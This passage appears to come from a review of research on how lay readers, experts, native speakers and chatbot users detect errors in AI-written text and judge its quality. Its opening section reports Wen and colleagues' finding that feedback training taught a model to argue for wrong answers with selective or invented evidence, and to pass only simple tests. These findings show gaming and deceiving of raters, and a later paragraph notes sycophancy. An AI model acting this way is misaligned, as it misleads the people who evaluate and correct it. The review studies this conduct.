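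| Raters | Material | Time and help | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues, lay readers | GPT-3 medical answers | Online survey | 13% |
| *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, programmers | ChatGPT programming answers | Four minutes a pair, web search, running code | 61% |
| Wen and colleagues, before feedback training | Answers about a passage | Three minutes, passage supplied | 53–59% |
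| Wen and colleagues, after feedback training | Answers about a passage | Three minutes, passage supplied | 30–35% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the groups, because the tasks differ and a rater can catch every error by rejecting every answer. Within Wen and colleagues' study, comparing results before and after the model's training is fair, since the questions are ones the model got wrong both times. Guessing between two answers would catch half of the errors. Readers did slightly better than that before the model was trained and much worse afterward, so the trained model's arguments were misleading them. The model's accuracy had barely changed, but it had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, which a reader can expose only by going back to the passage.

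Groups of three to five people with no time limit supplied the passages' correct answers, which shows that careful readers can answer the questions without being specialists. But these groups had not read a misleading argument first, and Wen and colleagues didn't test whether longer time limits would have kept their own readers from being misled.

In a parallel experiment, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write tests and run the program, and in a pilot study they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The benchmark that determined the right answer used about 34 tests, including harder cases. To imitate what people check, Wen and colleagues trained the model to pass the two simplest tests. Afterwards, the students accepted wrong programs 18 percentage points more often. The result is partly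 due to this design, but it illustrates that tools find only the errors a rater thinks to test for. Both experiments used small models that are now outdated. A current model would make fewer errors on the same tasks, but it is unknown whether people would catch a larger share of them.

Lay raters have a much better chance of catching errors when the source is short and easy to understand. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers mark errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from tables of data, which the workers could see. Anyone can tell that a forecast of mostly clear skies contradicts data showing rain on two days, or that a sentence about strong winds is unsupported if the data contain nothing about wind. The workers didn't need to know any meteorology, but they did need to be careful,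 and Kasner and colleagues selected them with a qualifying task. The study did not include subject experts, so it cannot show whether lay raters did as well as experts would have.

A search engine is a weaker substitute, because the rater has to find the right source and understand it. For *GPQA*, Rein and colleagues (2023) had specialists write 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The study tested answering questions, and checking someone else's answers may be easier when the reasoning is laid out step by step, or harder when it is persuasive. Still, neither searching nor expertise in another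 field came close to making up for a lack of training in the subject, so a chemist who rates biology answers may need to be treated as a lay rater.

### Cultural knowledge as expertise

Catching some errors takes knowledge unrelated to any profession. A story set in Bangladesh might send its main character to a coffee shop where any local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. An Indonesian story might use the scent of jasmine to suggest peace, although many Indonesian readers associate a sudden smell of jasmine with death and spirits. Both examples come from *JuICE* (2026), a collection of cultural and linguistic errors in text by language models. The researchers recruited 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh who had each spent at least half their life in their country. Two of them read each of 1,050 texts (stories, lists of ideas and pieces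 of advice) and marked whatever seemed wrong.

Looking up claims would not have replaced the native speakers. The researchers tried an automatic method that extracts claims from a text and checks them against outside evidence. Its agreement with the native speakers, measured by F1 score, was 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search, where 1 is perfect. In one response, a model wrote that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. The Korean annotators knew that these desserts don't exist there, though the claim sounds plausible because sweet garlic bread is common in Korea. Such errors are hard to catch by searching because web pages rarely say that a dessert doesn't exist.

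Even in 2026, the best language model tested found only 48% of the errors that people had found. The models did better with grammar and plain facts than with details that were out of place or had the wrong associations.

Native speakers also missed many errors, though they seemed able to recognize most of them when shown. In the Bengali responses, a native speaker marked 2.9 errors on average, while Gemini 3 Pro marked 9.5. When native speakers reviewed the model's findings, they accepted 91% of them, roughly three times as many errors as they had marked themselves. Across all the countries and languages, they accepted between 84% and 93% of the errors that models had found. Some of this agreement may be due to politeness or fatigue, since it is easier to accept a plausible objection than to dispute it. The researchers do not report planting false objections to check for this.

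Native speakers agreed less with one another. They confirmed 87% of the errors that another native speaker had marked in Bengali, but only 64% in American English. This is probably because most of the Bengali errors were surface mistakes such as wrong vocabulary, while about 70% of the American ones concerned tone, associations or fit, on which reasonable people can disagree. More than half of the annotators were under 25, so older readers might have objected to other things.

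*JuICE* did not test people from outside each culture, so it can't show how much better native speakers are than outsiders at catching these errors. But an outsider probably wouldn't question the jasmine, even with a search engine, unless they already had a reason to look it up.

### How experts miss errors and disagree

Professionals who find the same errors can still differ in how seriously they take them. When Freitag and colleagues had professional translators judge Chinese-to-English translation, the strictest gave 1.8 times as many error points as the most lenient, although both had the same training and a similar mix of texts. For German the ratio was 1.4. One German rater hardly ever marked a phrase as awkward, while another often did. A single expert's error count therefore depends on the rater as well as the text.

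Different experts may also notice different problems. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), specialists read research papers on microbes and cancer and listed each paper's limitations. Their lists overlapped much less than those of language models doing the same task, and the researchers describe the experts' points as complementary. People wrote these papers, and a limitation is not quite an error, but experts checking AI text are likely to differ in a similar way, so a second expert could find problems the first one missed.

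Subject experts can miss whole types of error that someone with different experience would notice. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes how a software developer and subject experts classified errors in a system that answers questions about scientific literature. They identified 49 types, of which 20 were common to both, 15 came only from the experts and 14 only from the developer. These are types of error rather than individual mistakes, so the counts show that neither list was complete but not who was more accurate. The experts put more weight on scholarly quality and consistency. In a later round of the study, experts noticed where a model had misunderstood a basic scientific principle or treated two technical concepts as one, errors that are hard to see without training in the field.

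Subject knowledge doesn't help an expert who doesn't check. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers know that citations can be checked and how to look up a case. A lay reader with access to a legal database could have discovered in a few minutes that the decisions did not exist.

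## Whether recognizing AI text helps a rater find its errors

Frequent chatbot users usually lack a professional's knowledge of the subject, but recognizing a text as AI-written may help them find its errors. They could read it more suspiciously, or first check the kinds of claims that chatbots tend to get wrong. They may not do either, though, and there is much less evidence about whether they do than about whether they can recognize AI text.

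The cues people use to recognize AI text are little help in judging its accuracy. The freelancers in the study by Russell and colleagues relied mainly on vocabulary, sentence structure and grammar. The word "testament" may suggest that AI wrote a sentence, but the sentence may be true or false. Russell and colleagues did not investigate factual accuracy because it did not seem to be a significant cue for their raters. They had also chosen articles that raters could judge without specialized knowledge. The raters' near-perfect majority vote on authorship therefore does not show how many false claims they would have caught.

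Quotations are a partial exception. The models wrote their articles from little more than a title and subtitle, so they had to invent most of what their sources said. A rater who noticed that a quotation sounded unnatural had probably also found a fabrication, whereas an invented dose or date usually reads like a real one.

### When authorship is evidence of an error

Recognizing AI text can help a rater guess which texts contain errors if AI texts are more likely to contain them. Suppose that 30% of AI texts and 5% of human texts on some subject contain a mistake. A rater who recognizes authorship perfectly but knows nothing about the subject flags every AI text as containing a mistake. In a set of 100 texts of each kind, the rater flags 30 of the 35 texts with a mistake (86%) and 70 of the 165 without one (42%). The rater's d′ is about 1.3, well above the 0.5 of the lay readers who judged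 medical answers for Shekar and colleagues, even though the rater can't identify any of the mistakes.

Flagging text as likely wrong because it seems AI-written backfires when people make more mistakes than the model. It is useless when every text is AI-written, because the rater then flags all of them. This is the case for raters who compare two outputs of a language model, and they already know that a model wrote both. Skill at detecting AI text can help them only if it comes with a better way of reading that text.

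### The JudgeGPT data

People can spot false statements without being able to tell whether a person or an AI wrote them, as Spitale and colleagues' respondents did with tweets. But the respondents' average scores don't show whether those who were better at spotting false tweets were also better at recognizing AI-written ones.

Loth and colleagues built a website, JudgeGPT, where participants use sliders to rate both the source and the authenticity of news fragments. These paired ratings could in principle show whether recognizing AI text helps a rater find its errors. *Can Humans Tell?* reports that participants who said they were familiar with fake news were more accurate on both scales, with correlations of 0.35 for source and 0.29 for authenticity. On its face, this suggests that one kind of knowledge improves both judgments.

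The result is too weak to support that conclusion. Nearly all of the fragments were machine-written, so a rater who was merely suspicious of every text would appear skilled on the source scale. The sample size is also doubtful. The paper reports 2,318 judgments from 1,054 participants, or 2.2 each, but gives a minimum of five per person and a median of 12, which would require almost 9,000 judgments. It also reports a correlation of −0.10 with political views and a p-value of 0.12, which together fit a sample of about 240 people. With 1,054 people, the p-value would be about 0.001.

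The correlations may not concern accuracy. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), an earlier analysis of JudgeGPT data, reported the same three correlations (0.35, 0.29 and −0.10) from only 154 people and 918 judgments. Its graph relates familiarity with fake news to participants' slider scores, where higher scores mean "machine" and "fake". If the correlations are with those scores, they show that people more familiar with fake news are more suspicious, not that they are more often right.

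A third paper, *Interrupting the Chain*, published in August 2026, supports this reading. In it, familiarity with fake news correlated at 0.20 with suspicion of machine authorship but at less than 0.12 with accuracy. However, the paper is best treated as another analysis of largely the same answers as *Can Humans Tell?*, not as separate evidence. It uses the same website and cites the same archived dataset, and its counts for the individual models add up to 2,355 judgments. That is the number implied by a statistical test in *Can Humans Tell?*, though it is more than that paper's stated total.

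*Interrupting the Chain* also compares truthful and false AI-written fragments:

| AI-written fragments | Got the origin right | Got the truthfulness right |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 44.6% | 65.8% |
| False | 58.6% | 75.1% |

Participants did better on both questions when the fragment was false, but this doesn't show that the two skills go together, because the table compares kinds of text rather than raters. A machine wrote all of these fragments, so the middle column is the share of "machine" answers, which was 14 points higher for false fragments. Perhaps participants took an implausible story as a sign of a machine. That belief would connect the two answers without making anyone better at either task, and it would lead people to mistake falsehoods written by humans for machine text. Participants could tell true fragments from false ones to some extent (a d′ of about 1.1), but there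 were too few human texts to measure reliably how well they could tell human writing from machine writing.

The scoring may have distorted these figures too. On JudgeGPT's sliders, 0.5 means the participant made no choice, but Loth and colleagues count any score of at least 0.5 as "machine" and "fake", so leaving both sliders untouched on a false AI fragment would count as two correct answers. They don't report how many such answers there were. The paper's overall accuracy for AI content, 58.4%, is also hard to reconcile with its figures for the faster half of answers (47.8%) and the slower half (56.4%), both of which are lower.

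Slower answers were also more accurate about truthfulness (74.1% against 67.3%), so people who take more care might score higher on both tasks even if neither skill helps the other. Over a session, however, accuracy in detecting fake news fell from 71.2% in the first ten responses to 60.9% in responses 21 to 30, while accuracy about AI origin stayed at around 56%. If this pattern is real, the two judgments place different demands on participants, but Loth and colleagues did not check whether it held within individual participants or arose because some people left early.

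Even if its numbers were sound, JudgeGPT would provide little evidence about how well raters detect a chatbot's accidental mistakes. Its false items are fake news, and Loth and colleagues checked the AI texts for factual consistency so that the study would not measure whether raters detect such mistakes.

### Whether experience teaches caution or reliance

People who use chatbots a lot have more chances to learn where chatbots fail. Users interviewed in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* said that ChatGPT's errors often concerned highly specific or technical topics. Some had expected high accuracy at first and became cautious after noticing errors. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of 192 people, also describes users adjusting their trust to the context.

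Users can only learn from the errors they notice. If a chatbot is wrong in 10 of 100 answers and a user notices two of the errors, the chatbot will seem 98% accurate. The user takes each missed error for a correct answer, so they trust the chatbot more and may stop checking. Heavy use could therefore make a person more careful or more reliant.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) ran the closest direct test in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answers, three of which were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or consult other AI tools, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot chose the Anopheles mosquito, which is a whole genus of insects. Catching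 that mistake requires reading the question carefully, and the style of the answer doesn't help.

The table converts some of Yazan and colleagues' estimates to odds ratios. Each ratio is the factor by which the odds change for a participant who scored one standard deviation higher on the trait, so 1 means no change.

| Participant's rating | Right answer when the chatbot was right | Right answer when the chatbot was wrong | Accepting the chatbot's wrong answer |
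|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 1.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Familiarity with the topic | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.15 |
| Chatbot literacy | 0.9 (not significant) | 1.5 | 0.9 (not significant) |

The first three traits mostly affected how readily people accepted an answer, whether right or wrong. In signal detection terms, this looks like bias rather than sensitivity. The result for familiarity is consistent with the benefits of subject knowledge, because people can feel familiar with a topic without having professional knowledge of it.

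Chatbot literacy, measured by participants' self-rated knowledge of seven AI-related concepts, looks more like a real skill. Participants with higher literacy answered correctly more often when the chatbot was wrong, and were not clearly less accurate when it was right. But they did not clearly reject the chatbot's wrong answer more often. Each question had four options, so a person could reject that answer and still choose another wrong one. Literacy may have helped people find the right answer once they were suspicious, rather than helping them notice the error.

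Frequent chatbot users had both higher literacy (r = 0.41) and higher trust (r = 0.33), so Yazan and colleagues left frequency of use out of their models. As a rough estimate, if frequency matters only through literacy and trust, someone who uses chatbots one standard deviation more than average would have about 5% higher odds of a right answer when the chatbot is wrong, but also about 19% higher odds of accepting its wrong answer. Both effects are small and uncertain, and they give no reason to expect frequent users to be much better at catching errors. It is also unclear whether trust affected error detection or the reverse, because participants rated their trust after the task, and catching a mistake may have lowered it.

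Participants seem to have checked answers out of personal habit rather than because something in an answer looked suspicious. Eighty-two people opened ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 never did, and a wrong answer from the chatbot had no detectable effect on whether people opened them. People who opened more of these pages were no more accurate.

Teaching AI literacy may not solve this problem. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) reports an experiment in which training users in AI literacy and prompting made the chatbot less likely to repeat their incorrect rankings back to them. Users' errors still got into its advice, which lowered the quality of both the advice and their final work. The training improved the advice people received, but this doesn't show that they got better at spotting bad advice.

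AI literacy questionnaires can also conflate recognizing AI text with finding its errors. On the scale in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), for example, people rate how far they agree that they can detect whether a conversation partner is an AI or a human. A high score may partly reflect confidence in recognizing AI, which is a poor predictor of even how accurately people recognize it.

### What an "AI-written" label does

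Any reader who sees a text labeled as AI-written learns what frequent chatbot users learn by recognizing its style. Experiments with labels therefore help show what readers do with that information.

Readers often believe a text less when it is labeled as AI-generated. Altay and Gilardi found that the label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines whether they were true or false, and whether a human or an AI had written them, according to *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026). *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar effect from an experiment on a representative sample of British adults. But Li and Yang found no significant change in perceived accuracy, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025).

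General distrust helps raters catch some errors, but it also makes them reject more accurate answers. If a label lowered the threshold for rejection by half a standard deviation, the lay readers in Shekar and colleagues' study would reject about 27% of inaccurate AI answers instead of 13%, and 13% of accurate ones instead of 5%. They would be no better at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

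A label would be more useful if it made people check. Prajod and colleagues had participants read short AI-assisted news articles and gave them a supposedly limited supply of tokens to spend on seeing an article's source. Participants spent 0.31 tokens per article without a label, 0.42 with a one-line label and 0.46 with a detailed one. This is weak evidence that labels prompt checking, because the analysis included only 34 people and everyone read the unlabeled articles first, so practice or curiosity about the tokens could have contributed to the increase. Participants mentioned interest in the topic more often than trust as a reason for checking. A token revealed only the source's logo and headline, and the researchers had planted no errors, so the study can't show whether more checking would have caught any. The analysis excluded another six people who had missed or not read a label,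 despite instructions to read it.

Warnings about errors may work better than labels about authorship. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 people genuine and deliberately falsified answers by GPT-3.5, half of them with a warning that the answers might contain inaccurate information. The warning lowered belief in the false answers but had no significant effect on belief in the genuine ones. The difference was small, and some of the falsehoods were easy to spot, such as "neon green" where the correct answer was white. Every answer came from a chatbot, so the benefit came from the reminder to look for mistakes rather than from information about who wrote the text.

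### An experiment that would test both skills

No published study appears to have tested how well lay crowdworkers, domain experts and frequent chatbot users detect both AI authorship and errors in the same texts. Such an experiment could use medical answers from physicians and current language models, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers from each source. Specialists who don't know the source of each answer would determine which ones are wrong. The errors should include natural mistakes from both sources, because planted ones may be unusually easy or hard to notice.

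The raters would need to include both physicians and people without medical training, and each group would need some members who regularly edit AI drafts and some who don't. Otherwise, a physician's skill with AI text could be mistaken for medical knowledge. Each rater would judge authorship for half of the answers and correctness for the other half, with the halves swapped between raters, so that no one's judgment of a text's authorship could influence their judgment of its correctness, or the reverse. The researchers would then calculate a separate d′ for each task and test whether, within each group and after adjusting for time spent, the raters who did better at one task also did better at the other.

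That comparison needs far more people than most studies of skilled raters have had. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% power takes about 85 raters, and more if each person judges too few texts to give a stable score. In a further round with new answers, the researchers could tell a random half of the raters whether a person or an AI wrote each answer, and record what all the raters looked up. If the informed raters had a higher d′ for errors, then knowing the author helped them find mistakes. They might instead reject more of the AI answers whether or not those were correct, which would mean the information had only made them more distrustful.

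## How expertise changes which text a rater prefers

A rater who compares two texts usually has to weigh clarity and completeness as well as errors. For example, one answer may be correct but hard to follow, while the other is clear but incomplete. Experts and lay readers often choose differently, partly because experts notice things that lay readers miss and partly because the two groups want different things from a text.

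### How an overall preference forms

One can think of a preference as a weighted sum. The rater compares the texts on correctness, completeness, style, length and ease of reading, and each difference counts in proportion to how much the rater cares about it:

preference for A over B = sum of (weight × perceived difference)

Expertise can change either factor. Suppose answer A to a medical question is correct but written in fragments, while answer B is fluent but contains a serious mistake. Using invented numbers, say A is 3 points better on correctness and 2 points worse on style and ease of reading combined.

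| Rater | Correctness (weight × difference seen) | Style and ease | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1 × 3 = 3 | −2 | +1 | A |
| Lay rater who misses the mistake | 1 × 0 = 0 | −2 | −2 | B |
| Lay rater who sees it and does not mind | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | −2 | −1.1 | B |

The two lay raters give the same label for different reasons. Researchers can tell them apart by pointing out the mistake, after which the first will switch to A and the second will still choose B. They can also ask raters to score each quality separately.

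Length is harder to classify because a long answer may be more complete or merely padded. A reader who doesn't know what a complete answer includes may take length as a sign of completeness, while an expert can see whether the extra sentences add anything. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a related finding that crowdworkers can rate many qualities of a text acceptably but have great difficulty judging whether it is useful or repetitive.

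A flaw that both texts share doesn't affect which one a rater prefers, however serious it is. The machine learning readers in the study by Akpinar and colleagues also compared the human, AI-written and AI-edited versions of the same abstract. They often criticized both the original and edited versions for giving no figures to support their claims. Editing had improved the wording without adding the missing results, so this objection gave readers no reason to choose one over the other.

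### Stories rated by crowdworkers and English teachers

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had raters score several qualities of a text separately, which helps show where lay readers and experts differ (*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*). For each of 200 story prompts from Reddit, they used one human-written story and one by GPT-2, both cut to at most 150 words. Mechanical Turk workers and three English teachers scored the stories from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. The table shows how much higher each group scored the human stories than GPT-2's.

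| Raters | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw one kind of story | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.31 |
| Workers who saw both side by side | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| English teachers | −0.06 | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 |

The first row gives ranges because Karpinska and colleagues had three different groups of workers score the human stories on three days. Depending on the day, workers either liked the human stories somewhat more than GPT-2's or liked them no better. The teachers clearly preferred the human stories, although they found GPT-2's grammar just as good.

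The first and last rows differ in more than expertise. Each group of workers saw only one kind of story, while the same three teachers scored the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later, so they already had a standard to apply. When workers saw a human story next to GPT-2's, the gaps between their scores for the two were about two-thirds as large as the teachers'. These workers marked GPT-2's stories down for straying from the prompt and also liked them less. Much of the workers' apparent tolerance for bad stories therefore arose because they did not notice how bad the stories were without a comparison.

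Many workers also hurried. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. One worker's median was 13 seconds, about a quarter of the fastest teacher's time. In one group, removing the hurried workers raised the average coherence score of the human stories from 3.92 to 4.33 but left likability almost unchanged (3.73 and 3.67). The teachers slowed down for GPT-2's stories, from an average of 70 seconds to 87. Nobody had told them that a machine wrote these stories, and they said they had spent time trying to work out what the author meant.

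### Poems that lay readers prefer

Sometimes a lay reader notices the same feature as an expert but takes it for a flaw. Brian Porter explains in Smithsonian magazine that Emily Dickinson sometimes broke the expected rhyme on purpose and that ChatGPT's imitations of her never did. Someone who rarely reads poetry may well hear the broken rhyme as a mistake. In the weighted sum, expertise changes the sign of that feature's weight. The same thing happened in Freitag and colleagues' study, where crowdworkers marked down the free translation.

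In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery ran an authorship test, then asked 696 other people to rate five poems by famous poets and five ChatGPT imitations on 14 qualities, using seven-point scales. The AI poems averaged 1.05 points higher for overall quality, and each outscored every human poem. They were clearly ahead on every other quality except originality. Porter and Machery suggest that lay readers prefer the AI poems because they are simpler, and mistake the human poems' complexity for incoherence.

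The experiment had no group of poets or critics, so it doesn't measure how much lay and expert taste differ. It also used only one poem per poet, either a real one or an imitation. Some of the gap could come from which poets had their real work included, especially since the ten poets ranged from Chaucer, who wrote in the 14th century, to a living poet.

### Trained writers and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) directly compares expert and lay preferences. The experts were 28 people with training from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs, the usual professional training for American creative writers. The lay readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online. Both groups read pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words, one by an MFA-trained writer and one by AI, that imitated one of 50 acclaimed authors, such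 as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Without knowing which was which, readers chose which excerpt was the better imitation and which was better written.

Chakrabarty and colleagues first gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions as the human writers. They then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors and repeated the comparison. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt.

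| Readers | AI text | Better imitation | Better writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Prompted | 29% | 27% |
| General readers | Prompted | 51% | 57% |
| Trained writers | Fine-tuned | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | Fine-tuned | 80% | 70% |

The percentages for fine-tuned text are the paper's own estimates, and those for prompted text are calculated from its odds ratios. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which makes it the square of the ordinary odds. For example, a ratio of 5.42 corresponds to a choice rate of 70%, where the ordinary odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33, and 2.33 squared is about 5.4. The paper describes the trained writers' ratio of 0.13 for the quality of prompted text as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing, but in ordinary odds they preferred human writing by less than three to one.

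The trained writers still clearly disagreed with the general readers, who slightly preferred the AI text. Fine-tuning then shifted the trained writers' quality preferences toward the AI text by 31 percentage points, compared with 13 for the general readers. These shifts are approximate because the two sets of comparisons covered different numbers of authors and models. Still, the trained writers evidently objected to something in the prompted text that fine-tuning could remove, rather than to all AI-written text.

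Chakrabarty and colleagues think the recognizable AI style, especially its clichés, put trained writers off. An automatic detector called Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts as AI-written, 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and none of the human ones. When comparing human and prompted AI excerpts, trained writers were much less likely to choose an excerpt with a high detector score, while general readers did not penalize such excerpts. However, the score in that comparison shows little more than whether a human or an AI wrote the text. Measurable features of style, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for only about 16% of the score's effect on the trained writers' choices.

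General readers may have missed the clichés, or noticed them and not cared. Their choices alone don't show which. Researchers could investigate by marking the clichés in some of the excerpts and seeing whether general readers change their minds.

### How believed authorship affects preference

Trained writers might have rejected the prompted excerpts because they suspected that AI wrote them, rather than because the writing was worse. Experiments show that believing a text is by AI can lower its ratings. Porter and Machery told some participants that all ten poems were by human poets and others that the same ten were by AI. The second group rated the poems 0.81 points lower on average. Akpinar and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which people rated identical texts far more favorably when they were labeled "Human" rather than "AI".

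Labels can also increase readers' preference for AI-edited text. When Akpinar and colleagues told readers how each abstract had been written, 55% chose the version that AI had edited. Readers who weren't told showed no significant preference among the three versions. People may want poems to be written by a person but not mind AI editing a scientist's prose. These readers all used language models, and some worked at the same company as the researchers, so other scientists might be less receptive to AI editing.

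Beliefs about authorship that readers form on their own are harder to study because, as Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge, readers may infer the author from the quality of the text. Their ratings hardly support their finding that readers who had to guess preferred abstracts they believed to be human-written. On scales from −2 to 2, abstracts believed to be human-written scored higher than those believed to be AI-written for engagement (0.51 against 0.43) and conciseness (0.78 against 0.56), but lower for clarity (0.53 against 0.59) and trust (0.32 against 0.44). Readers attributed only ten abstracts entirely to AI, too few to conclude much from these differences.

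Wang and colleagues ran a preference experiment with ten annotators who had earlier been good at recognizing AI text. The annotators chose among a human text, a machine text written from an ordinary prompt and one written from a prompt designed to make it seem more human, or rejected all three. The six datasets were Chinese answers and student essays, Russian news and summaries, and Arabic summaries and tweets. Annotators preferred the human text in about half of the cases. On the summaries and tweets, where they had been less accurate at recognizing authorship, they preferred a machine text in at least two-thirds of cases.

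Wang and colleagues conclude that people who recognize a human author are biased towards that author's text, while people who are unsure tend to favor machine text. The second conclusion is weaker than it looks because two of the three texts were machine-written, so an annotator choosing at random would pick a machine text two-thirds of the time. Only a share well above two-thirds would show that annotators favored machine text. Choosing the human text half of the time does show a preference, since chance would give one-third.

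But bias may not be the cause, because the texts that were easiest to recognize may also have differed most in quality. The annotators said they preferred the human essays for being more coherent and sincere. They said that the machine essays changed subject abruptly, repeated the title to give an impression of unity, and had a lecturing tone. These faults make an essay worse to read as well as easier to identify as machine-written.

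On emotional questions from the Chinese site Zhihu, three of four annotators also preferred the machine's answers, partly because some of the human ones were mean-spirited. Annotators could tell almost perfectly which Zhihu answers were human, so any bias towards human authors was too weak to outweigh the unkindness. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* also found that ratings depended on the particular texts. Participants rated the AI text higher in three of ten pairs, where the human text was informal, with typos and incomplete sentences. They preferred the human text in one pair and saw no difference in the other six.

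The best evidence for bias in Wang and colleagues' study comes from the Russian news, where all the annotators judged the same dataset, so differences between datasets can't explain their preferences. One annotator recognized every human text and preferred human writing, while two others were less accurate and preferred machine writing. But this compares only one person with two, and a reader who dislikes machine prose may recognize it for that reason. A bias remains plausible, given how labels affect preferences, but differences in quality explain more of the results.

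After fine-tuning made AI text hard for a detector to recognize, the trained writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study no longer preferred human text. Fine-tuning may have improved the writing or hidden its source, so this result doesn't show whether the writers had objected to the writing itself or to its being AI-generated. Giving half of the writers false labels would help separate the two explanations. If they still rejected an AI excerpt produced by prompting alone when they believed a colleague had written it, they would be objecting to the writing itself.

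### How far experts agree with one another

Expert preferences are more useful as a standard if experts agree with each other. The table shows how much they agree, where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The figures for teachers and trained writers come from different statistics and tasks, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Raters | Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
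| English teachers | Likability of human stories | −0.01 |
| English teachers | Likability of GPT-2 stories | −0.07 |
| English teachers | Relevance of GPT-2 stories | 0.54 |
| Trained writers | Better writing, human or prompted AI | 0.41 |
| Trained writers | Better writing, human or fine-tuned AI | 0.67 |
| General readers | Better writing, human or prompted AI | 0.08 |
| General readers | Better writing, human or fine-tuned AI | 0.12 |

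The teachers did not agree at all on which stories were likable, though on average they liked the human ones more. Both can be true because Karpinska and colleagues calculated agreement separately for human and GPT-2 stories, which leaves out the difference between the two kinds. Averaging the teachers' scores therefore reliably shows which source is better, but one teacher's score is a poor guide to whether another would enjoy a particular story.

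Some disagreement between experts comes from carelessness or lack of information. Two of the teachers met to discuss the 60 ratings of grammar, coherence and relevance on which they had differed most. They first scored the stories again without seeing their earlier scores, and in about 20% of cases one of them contradicted their own earlier rating. They also often disagreed because one teacher lacked general knowledge that the story required. After discussion they agreed on 80% of the stories, and the remaining differences came from how strict each of them was. They did not try to settle likability, which Karpinska and colleagues considered too subjective.

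Trained writers agreed with each other much more than general readers did when choosing between two excerpts. If human and AI excerpts had won equally often, the trained writers' agreement of 0.67 would mean that two of them made the same choice for about 84% of pairs, compared with 56% for two general readers. The trained writers chose the fine-tuned AI only 58% of the time, so their close agreement evidently came from a shared view of which excerpts were good, regardless of source.

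Agreement among the experts doesn't prove that they are right. The trained writers had attended similar programs, where they may have learned the same conventions, and they had also written the human excerpts, though none judged their own. General readers agreed little with one another, which Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute to diverse tastes, but their choices weren't random, since as a group they chose the AI text 70% of the time. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again would show how much of their disagreement is stable taste and how much is guesswork.

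### Whose taste should count

Expert taste is the better target when lay readers would share it if they knew more. Patients who prefer a fluent medical answer with a dangerous mistake do not want the mistake, so a physician's choice serves them better than their own. The same can be true of style. Mechanical Turk workers liked GPT-2's stories less after seeing a human-written one, so their first judgment was a poor guide to what they would enjoy. Chatbot users read a lot of similar prose and may tire of phrases they liked at first, as trained writers may already have done.

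However, a text usually has to serve people who aren't experts. Readers get little from a poem they can't follow, and a detailed abstract may suit a specialist but confuse other readers. Even experts disagree about how much detail is right. In the study by Akpinar and colleagues, some readers found the technical depth of human-written abstracts well balanced, while others found it excessive. Experts may also apply professional standards to a task that doesn't need them. For example, an expert in poetry might object to rhyme in a birthday card verse, even though the person who asked for it probably wants it to rhyme.

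The same question arises in the argument over ChatGPT's poems. Davis (2024) judges the poems by their craft in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. In a 2024 post about the study, Marginal Revolution anticipates this kind of criticism and says that poor public taste does little to weaken the result. Both can be right, depending on what the preferences are meant to show. The preferences of people who rarely read poetry are weak evidence of whether ChatGPT writes as well as Dickinson, but they are the best evidence of what those people would rather read. Even then, they hold for this set of poems and might change with practice.

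Deferring to lay readers doesn't produce a single standard either. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, raters preferred the AI-generated title to the published title of a medical paper in 61.8% of 1,049 comparisons. But five of the 21 raters preferred the human-written titles overall, so a model trained on the majority's preferences would serve those five less well.

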